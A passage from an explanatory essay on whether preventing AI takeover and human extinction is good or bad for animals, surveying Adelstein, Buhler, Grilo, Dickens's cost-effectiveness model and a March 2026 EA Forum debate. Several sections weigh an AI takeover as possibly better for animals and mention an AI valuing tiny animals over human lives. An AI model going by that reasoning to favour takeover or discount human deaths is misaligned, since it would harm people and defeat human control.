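Other commenters doubted other steps in the argument. Nick Laing thinks nematodes, if they feel anything, probably have good lives, since they mostly live without the constant stress of a hunted deer. St Jules noted that death by pesticide can be more drawn out than a natural death, perhaps enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer animals. He thinks grazing reduces invertebrate suffering but calls himself clueless about crops, meaning he has no good reason to think their total effects are more likely good than bad, or the reverse.

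### Adelstein's long-run case

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, looks further ahead in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* (2025). He starts from the premise that most wild animals have bad lives, because most die painfully within about a week of birth. Nearly all animals are arthropods, so for him the question is mainly whether humans will increase or reduce arthropod numbers over millions of years.

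People have clearly reduced insect numbers so far, but Adelstein lists several ways this could reverse. Small animals that breed fast recover best after a mass extinction. Warm places have more insects than cold ones, and humans are warming the planet. Life also sometimes ends up more diverse after a mass extinction than before it, as it did after the end-Triassic extinction.

He thinks the opposing considerations are stronger. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, ocean ecosystems were unstable for nearly two million years, and the number of species took about ten million years to recover. The climate should return to normal within about 100,000 years after people stop emitting greenhouse gases, so any boost to insects from warming would fade much sooner. Deserts are harsh but have few insects, while rainforests are full of them, which suggests that plant growth affects insect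 numbers more than a harsh environment's tendency to favour fast breeders does.

The evidence is thin in places. Adelstein got the ranking of habitats by arthropod numbers from ChatGPT, and much of the fossil evidence concerns the number of species, not the number of animals. When a commenter objected to relying on species counts, Adelstein replied that diversity is the best proxy available for the distant past. A harder problem comes from Brian Tomasik, who estimates that each person prevents about 14 million insect-years per year but also found that the plant growth left for wildlife barely changed between 1910 and 2005. If food supply limits the number of small animals, humans may have reduced the total much less than surveys of declining species suggest.

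Adelstein concludes that humans will reduce animal suffering in the long run "at maybe 65% confidence". He is more confident in the narrower claim that civilisation will keep wild populations down for as long as it lasts, provided it doesn't spread wildlife into space, and that claim matters more for extinction. Most of his doubt about whether human survival would be good for animals therefore seems to come from possibilities like terraformed planets and suffering digital minds. He leans towards thinking such technologies will do more good than harm, but gives little argument for this.

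### Buhler's case for agnosticism

Jim Buhler's *AI Safety and Cross-Species Robustness*, posted during the EA Forum's *AGI and animals debate week* in March 2026, argues against presuming that reducing AI x-risk is good for animals.

Buhler starts with farms. Animal farming would presumably end if an AI took control from humans, since the AI would continue it only more or less by chance. So preventing a takeover harms farmed animals if their lives are net negative, even if humans would have abolished farming later. In that case, preventing a takeover is good for animals overall only if it helps wild animals more than it harms farmed ones. Buhler considers four ways this could happen.

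Buhler knows of nobody who expects humans to fill other planets with happy animals, though this is possible. Buhler thinks that people who wanted to create many happy beings would choose humans or digital minds instead.

An AI takeover might wipe out wildlife, which would be a loss if wild animals have lives worth living. But most writers on wild animal ethics think those lives are bad overall, and Buhler distinguishes between suspending judgement about that view and assuming that the lives are good overall.

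Humans might deliberately improve life in the wild. This would require them to care about suffering they didn't cause, coordinate on a huge scale, and avoid making things worse in ecosystems they poorly understand. The gains would also have to make up for the harm people accidentally do to wild animals, for example with pesticides, underwater noise and fires.

Humans might also keep reducing the number of wild animals without meaning to, which would be good if those animals have bad lives. Adelstein makes this argument, and Buhler calls it the most popular one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz supported it by extrapolating from past declines in wild populations, but Buhler objects that they don't explain why the trend should hold through changes as dramatic as those ahead. He also writes that nothing makes Adelstein's 65% more reasonable than, for example, 37%, which would lead to the opposite conclusion.

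Buhler adds that an improvement in the wild might still be too small to outweigh the suffering on farms. Wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones, but the comparison depends on how much humans change the welfare of each group. Humans cause all the suffering on farms, while even very successful efforts in the wild might relieve only a small fraction of the suffering there. He thinks people should remain agnostic about whether preventing an AI takeover is good or bad for animals, and should not rank causes by assuming either.

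### Whether 65% is better grounded than 37%

In the formula for $p$, let $a$ now be the probability that humans reduce the number of small wild animals. Someone who sets $a$ at 0.9 gets $p = 0.65$ if they are 69% sure that those animals have net negative lives, and $p = 0.37$ if they are 34% sure. So the gap between these two values of $p$ can come entirely from different judgements about what it is like to be an insect or a mite.

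Temperate grassland has 70,000 to 170,000 mites and springtails per square metre, while the fields that replace it have 11,000 to 37,000. This gives some reason to set $a$ above one half for those animals, at least while humans stay on Earth. There is no such evidence for nematodes.

There is much less evidence about the quality of their lives. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably predominates in nature, because most animals produce far more young than can survive. Ng and a colleague, Zach Groff, later found an error in the model, and the corrected version doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. An early death may be agonising, but it may also be quick, and evolution may tend to reduce pain that uses energy without helping an animal escape.

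Buhler therefore seems right that little supports 69% over 34%, and his doubts about space apply to $a$ as well. He goes too far if he means that no evidence bears on the question. His agnosticism also relies on the contested view that a gut estimate gives no reason to act when no feedback has trained it. Someone who thinks people should always act on their best guess, however shaky, can keep the 65% and reject his conclusion.

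### A break-even calculation

An illustration with made-up quantities shows how much rides on this probability. Let $F$ be the extra farmed-animal suffering if humans survive. Let $W$ be the size of the effect on wild animals, which is good with probability $p$ and otherwise equally bad. The expected effect on wild animals is $pW - (1-p)W$, so survival helps animals only if

$$(2p-1)\,W > F$$

For survival to pass the test, farmed suffering has to be less than $0.30W$ at $p = 0.65$, and less than about $0.17W$ at Grilo's 58.7%. At 37%, the left side is negative, so survival always fails.

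The required probability depends on how large $W$ is relative to $F$. Rearranging gives $p > \tfrac{1}{2} + F/(2W)$, so if the wild effect is a hundred times the farmed one, any probability above 50.5% is enough. The gap is even larger in Grilo's figures. With an exponent of 1, the harm to poultry from an average person's diet is about 0.02 DALYs a year, while the soil effect of an extra year of life in a low-income country is about 30 QALYs. Buhler's point that the wild effect might be too small therefore matters little to someone who counts soil animals, and the sign depends almost entirely on whether $p$ is above or below one half. For someone who leaves soil animals out, $W$ is far smaller and the suffering on farms could easily determine the sign.

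### If the AI destroys wildlife too

So far the comparison has assumed that wild animals survive after humans lose control. For anyone who thinks wild animals mostly suffer, a takeover that ended all animal life would change the sign of the answer again, so the answer also depends on how likely such a takeover is.

Suppose wild lives are net negative, ignore farms, and set total wild suffering without humans at 1. Humans who stay in control reduce it by a fraction $h$. An AI takeover ends it with probability $q$, by destroying wildlife, and otherwise leaves it at 1. Expected suffering is then $1-h$ under humans and $1-q$ after a takeover, so human control is better for wild animals only if $h > q$. Adelstein's conservative estimate is that humans have reduced insect numbers by 10%. If they never reduce wild suffering by more than that, his conclusion reverses when $q$ is above 10%. If wild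 lives are net positive, the risk that an AI would destroy wildlife is instead a reason to prefer human survival.

Humans with advanced AI might eliminate wildlife too. Michael Dickens suggests in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (2026) that a superintelligence aligned with human wishes would eventually restructure the Earth to make full use of its resources, leaving no wild animals. That would push $h$ towards 1, and human control would do at least as well as a takeover on this measure. The two futures would then differ only in how many years of farming and of life in the wild they contained before wildlife disappeared, and in whether anyone had taken wildlife to other planets by then.

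## How donors who put animals first weigh work on AI risk

Donors who care most about animals have to decide what to do about AI risk even though nobody has settled whether human extinction would be good or bad for animals. Some fund ordinary animal charities and no AI work. Others fund general AI safety, or alignment-to-animals, work meant to make advanced AI take animal welfare into account. Several of their reasons have little to do with that unsettled question.

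### Grilo's move away from AI safety

Vasco Grilo had given 78% of his donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mainly supports AI safety, before concluding that animal welfare was a better use of money. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) disputed the calculation usually used to rank extinction risk first. The calculation multiplies the reduction in risk per dollar (he used 2.17 × 10^−13) by the expected size of the future (1.40 × 10^52 human lives), giving about 3 × 10^39 lives per dollar.

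Grilo objects that preventing extinction mostly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as one where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compares this to a pen missing from a desk, which could in principle be millions of kilometres away but is almost certainly still in the house.

Suppose a dollar reduces the probability of extinction by $\varepsilon$, and the futures that gain that probability are worth $s$ lives on average. The benefit is then $\varepsilon s$ lives. In the usual calculation, $s$ is 1.40 × 10^52. Grilo illustrates his view with a curve on which the added probability falls off as $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the number of lives in the future, which makes $s$ one life. That curve is far too steep to take literally, and he isn't committed to its exact shape, but a gentler one may not make $s$ small enough to support his view. If only a billionth of the moved probability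 went to futures of average size, $s$ would still be about 10^43.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied by analogy that birth takes up about 0.0001% of a person's life, yet medical care during birth can raise life expectancy by a much larger percentage. He also imagined a new risk with a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately. Removing it would restore 1% of the future's expected value, however large that value is. Grilo agreed, but thought removing such a risk would be practically impossible, because risks get harder to reduce as more is at stake. Cotton-Barratt answered that this may be true as a pattern across cases, but raising the stakes doesn't itself make a given task harder.

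Grilo also said he knows of no intervention with a measured effect on welfare that lasts more than a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt thinks people are too bad at measuring long-run effects for this to show much. Cotton-Barratt seems to have the stronger case, because Grilo's argument depends on long-run effects being almost impossible, and he has shown only that nobody has measured one.

Fin Moorhouse's reply matters more for animals. He described a healthy young castaway who must cross the sea on a raft and will probably live for decades if the crossing succeeds. If humanity is in that position, preventing extinction makes very good futures more likely. But Moorhouse also described a case where preventing extinction makes both futures better than nothing and futures worse than nothing more likely, and someone would have to explain why that is good. Grilo had left wild animals out of his sketch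 because he didn't know whether their lives are good. So a donor can reject Grilo's argument about size and still have no reason to fund AI safety for the sake of animals.

### The bet with Colbourn

Grilo also thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone soon. He puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year over the next decade. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, told him that AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms of their bet.

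Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses. The bet is still open, with payment due in January 2028. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive about 60% of the money to do better than investing his €10,000 and donating it later. He expected to receive 90%, which would mean about $8,700 in extra donations. In 2024 he planned to send the money to The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals. He will make the final choice in December 2027, and his views on soil animals have changed a good deal since 2024.

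The bet is weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than it seems. When commenters told Colbourn that a loan would have been cheaper, he answered that he couldn't get one from a bank and mainly wanted to show how seriously he took the risk. He also gave humanity about a 50% chance of getting through the next five years, so losing the bet wouldn't refute him. And he would owe the money even if AI had taken control but left him alive, so the bet doesn't test disempowerment.

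Colbourn is no less worried now. In *AI Risk timelines* (2026), he put the chance of AGI that year at 10% and argued that people should treat the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not a 50% chance, as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. He has also made a smaller bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. According to Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Colbourn received $250 and will repay $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

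### The March 2026 debate week

Funding general AI safety would be a cost-effective way to help animals if futures that go well for humans also tend to go well for animals. The EA Forum held a debate week on this from 23 to 29 March 2026. *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week* worded the debate statement as "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals", and defined "probably" as a 70% chance. The discussion thread (Tremlett 2026, in *AGI & Animals*) left out "probably".

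Steven Rouk described the chart of the final vote as showing a slight majority for disagreement, with one cluster who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a large gap at "mostly agree". A position on the slider doesn't clearly show what the voter believes. Michael Dickens put the chance at about 70%, which was the threshold, and wondered whether that meant he should vote in the middle. Jim Buhler voted for complete disagreement because he thinks nobody should believe the statement, but he doesn't think anyone should believe the opposite either.

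Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, estimated about 30%. He started at 50% and lowered his estimate because he expects a successful AGI to adopt roughly the values of an average person today, who tolerates factory farming and rarely thinks about suffering in the wild. If those values become permanent, moral progress stops. He also thinks an earlier AGI would be worse for animals because people would have had less time to change their minds.

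Dickens explained his 70% in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* (2026). He gives a 30% chance to worlds where people have time to solve alignment properly, because AI progress is slow or because they deliberately stop it, and a 15% chance to worlds where something like today's methods turns out to work. A deep solution would have the AI act on what people would want after long reflection, and he thinks that would be good for animals 80% of the time. For today's methods he sees no reason to move from 50%. The average over those worlds is

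$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.50}{0.30 + 0.15} = 0.70$$

Swapping the weights, so that easy alignment is twice as likely as the deep kind, would lower this to 60%.

Part of the gap between 30% and 70% comes from definitions. Eckerström Liedholm requires animals' good experiences to outweigh their bad ones, and the ratio of good to bad is undefined in a future with no animals at all. Dickens counts a future with no wild animals as an improvement, because their suffering has ended.

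Aidan Kankyoku, an animal campaigner, also said 70%, but he concluded that animals need alignment work of their own. People who work on AI safety would find a 30% chance of catastrophe for humans intolerable, and he thinks even a 10% chance of catastrophe for animals should alarm them. *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week* summarises his view that both causes are part of one movement to make AI go well. He suggests that animal campaigners use their experience of pressuring companies to win safety commitments from AI labs, and that safety researchers give animals more attention in return. He accepts that lobbying labs about values could encourage every other interest group to do the same, and that animals would probably lose that contest.

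*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues for sticking with general AI safety. ("AI-pilled" means convinced that AI will soon transform the world.) The author doubts that factory farms will survive once people can make good meat without them, worries more about people filling space with nature reserves, and thinks AI safety researchers already take animals seriously. A commenter replied that most of these researchers don't, and that they tend to assume without much argument that an AI aligned with humans will care about animals. The author also thinks that training an AI to be indifferent to animals might damage its values more broadly. If so, training AI to care about animals could protect people too, but this is a guess that nobody seems to have tested.

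None of these estimates covers whether animals would be better off if humans lost control, because the statement assumes a good outcome for humans. One voter in Tremlett's thread, Jo_, compared futures with and without human control. Jo_ thought most of them would be good for animals either way, but that a small chance of spreading wildlife to other planets could outweigh them all. Jo_ put that chance at 0.1% or less for a rogue AI and at least ten times higher for a human-friendly one, which would make human control worse for animals. Jo_ didn't act on this because so much else was uncertain, including what digital minds would experience.

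### Dickens's model

Dickens compared the two kinds of alignment work in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*. In the model, a dollar is worth more when the whole problem costs less to solve. Alignment-to-animals is the cheaper problem, but solving it helps only if someone also solves general alignment and the resulting AI would otherwise have been bad for animals.

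| Input | Dickens's value |
|---|---|
| Chance that people solve general alignment ($p$) | 12% |
| Chance that aligned AI is good for animals by default ($g$) | 70% |
| Badness of a bad aligned future for animals, if a good one scores 1 ($b$) | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| How many times cheaper alignment-to-animals is ($k$) | 3 to 30 |
| Field-building multiplier, for the later work that early spending attracts ($m$) | 1 to 10 |

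The 12% comes from comparing how much people are likely to invest with a cost somewhere between $1 billion and $1 trillion. Dickens chose the ranges for $k$ and $m$ by intuition. General alignment gets no multiplier because it is already well known.

A short formula reproduces his result for the value of a dollar spent on alignment-to-animals, as a multiple of one spent on general alignment:

$$R = \frac{p\,(1-g)(1+b)\,m\,k}{g-(1-g)\,b}$$

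The numerator is the effect on animals of alignment-to-animals, which turns a future worth $-b$ into one worth 1. The denominator is the effect on animals of general alignment. If the ranges are lognormal, $m$ averages about 4, $k$ about 12 and $b$ about 0.04, which gives $R \approx 2.7$. Dickens's 90% interval runs from 0.34 to 7.9, so he regards the choice as close.

Fixing the field-building multiplier at 1 reverses the result and makes general alignment 1.5 times as good for animals. So the ranking depends on whether early money draws other people and funders into the field, which is very hard to know in advance. Other changes would strengthen the result. Dickens's own intuition is that $p$ is nearer 20%, which would raise $R$ to about 4.4. Using Eckerström Liedholm's 30% for $g$ would raise $R$ to about 16, though his definition of a good outcome isn't quite the same.

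Dickens is least sure about $b$. He chose a small value because he expects a good future to be deliberately designed for flourishing, but says one could reasonably use 100 or more if a bad future would be full of wild animal suffering. Under the formula, the result turns negative once $b$ passes about 2.3, which means general alignment work harms animals.

### If misaligned AI isn't neutral

The model gives misaligned AI a score of 0 for animals, which is right if the AI destroys all animal life. Dickens acknowledges that the true score could be different. He thinks misaligned AI would most likely improve on the present by ending wild animal suffering, but might instead increase suffering enormously.

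Let $u$ be the value of a misaligned AI for animals on the same scale. General alignment work replaces that outcome, so its benefit falls by $u$. The bottom line becomes $g-(1-g)b-u$, and the top line doesn't change.

| Value of misaligned AI for animals ($u$) | Alignment-to-animals as a multiple of general alignment |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 1.1 |
| 0 (Dickens's assumption) | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 |
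| 0.6 | 21 |
| above 0.69 | general alignment harms animals |

If a takeover leaves wild animals alive and they mostly suffer, the outcome probably scores only slightly below 0 on Dickens's scale, because his good future is so much better than anything today. The ratio therefore barely changes. General alignment ranks higher only if misaligned AI is more bad for animals than the good future is good for them.

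For a donor who counts only suffering, however, the best possible future scores 0, and so does a takeover that ends all animal life. Compared with that takeover, general alignment can only make things worse for animals, because some aligned futures contain suffering that the takeover would have prevented. Alignment-to-animals still helps, since it makes those futures less likely. Such a donor can support alignment-to-animals without having any animal-welfare reason to support AI safety in general.

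### Why Dickens would rather fund a pause

Dickens's first choice is advocacy for a pause on building superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. He puts the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at 40%. Before building the model, he already thought pause advocacy was better than extra alignment research, but he was unsure how it compared with alignment-to-animals. In the model, alignment-to-animals did not look dramatically better than general alignment, so he concluded that pause advocacy is probably better than both.

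That doesn't quite follow. If alignment-to-animals is 2.7 times as good for animals as general alignment, pause advocacy would have to be more than 2.7 times as good as general alignment to rank above it, and he didn't model pause advocacy. His other estimates give him a better argument. A pause would leave time for the deep solutions that he thinks are 80% likely to be good for animals, so that people wouldn't have to rely on methods he puts at 50%. But factory farms would probably keep running during the pause.

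### What alignment-to-animals receives

Dickens assumed that people had spent almost nothing on alignment-to-animals. That is still nearly true, though funders have begun to offer money. *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals* offered just over $300,000 from the Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute, with an April 2026 deadline and typical grants of $10,000 to $50,000. The call covered AI and animals broadly, including training and research.

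Frontier Animals, whose author raises money for animal welfare groups, reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund opened an animal welfare round of $2–4 million in 2026 but might not pay anything out until 2027. The same post counts only one small organisation working directly on alignment for animals, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, which tests how AI models treat animal welfare. It moved to Mexico because it couldn't afford rent elsewhere, while general AI safety has received billions of dollars.

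In April 2026, Abramovitch and Austin launched a fund that makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 in under a week (*Manifund's Falcon Fund*, 2026). The fund covers animal welfare generally, with a particular interest in AI. Abramovitch and Austin argue that AI safety funders mostly ignore animals, while animal funders assume the world will look much the same in ten years.

These sums hardly affect Dickens's assumption. Even at the low end of his ranges, alignment-to-animals would cost about $33 million, a thirtieth of the $1 billion cost of solving alignment. Frontier Animals also reports that the animal movement has almost no technical talent, so a shortage of people may limit the field more than a shortage of money.

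### Supporting AI safety while agnostic

Buhler argues that nobody knows whether preventing an AI takeover is good for animals. His argument doesn't rule out supporting AI safety, but he finds problems with each of the three justifications he considers.

A donor could put humans first, perhaps on the grounds that animals matter much less or that humans will vastly outnumber them in the long run. Donors who put animals first have already rejected this option. Anyone who takes it would have to defend those claims despite deep uncertainty, and then show that AI safety is a better way to help people than work that doesn't put animals at risk, such as treating cluster headaches.

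Another approach is to set aside effects that nobody can predict and act on the rest. A donor could ignore the effects on animals, count the benefit to humans and fund AI safety. Buhler asks why the effects should be divided that way. A donor could just as well set aside the effects on humans and wild animals together and count only those on farmed animals. AI safety would then look harmful, because human survival prolongs farmed animals' suffering. A donor who cares mostly about animals would probably find this second grouping more natural.

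The remaining option is to pair AI safety with enough animal-focused work to offset any harm to animals. That work must not hurt people, and Eckerström Liedholm worries that some of it could. He thinks an AI built around idealised values would probably be harder to make safe than an obedient one. He also thinks an AI that gave great weight to tiny, numerous animals might treat human deaths as minor.

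The donor also has to work out how much to give to each kind of work. If misaligned AI would be nearly as good for animals as the best aligned future ($u = 0.9$), then in Dickens's model about 12 cents of alignment-to-animals work would offset the harm from each dollar of general alignment work. Setting the field-building multiplier to 1 raises the offset to about 47 cents. At $u = 0$ the donor needs no offset, and an agnostic has no way to choose between these values of $u$.
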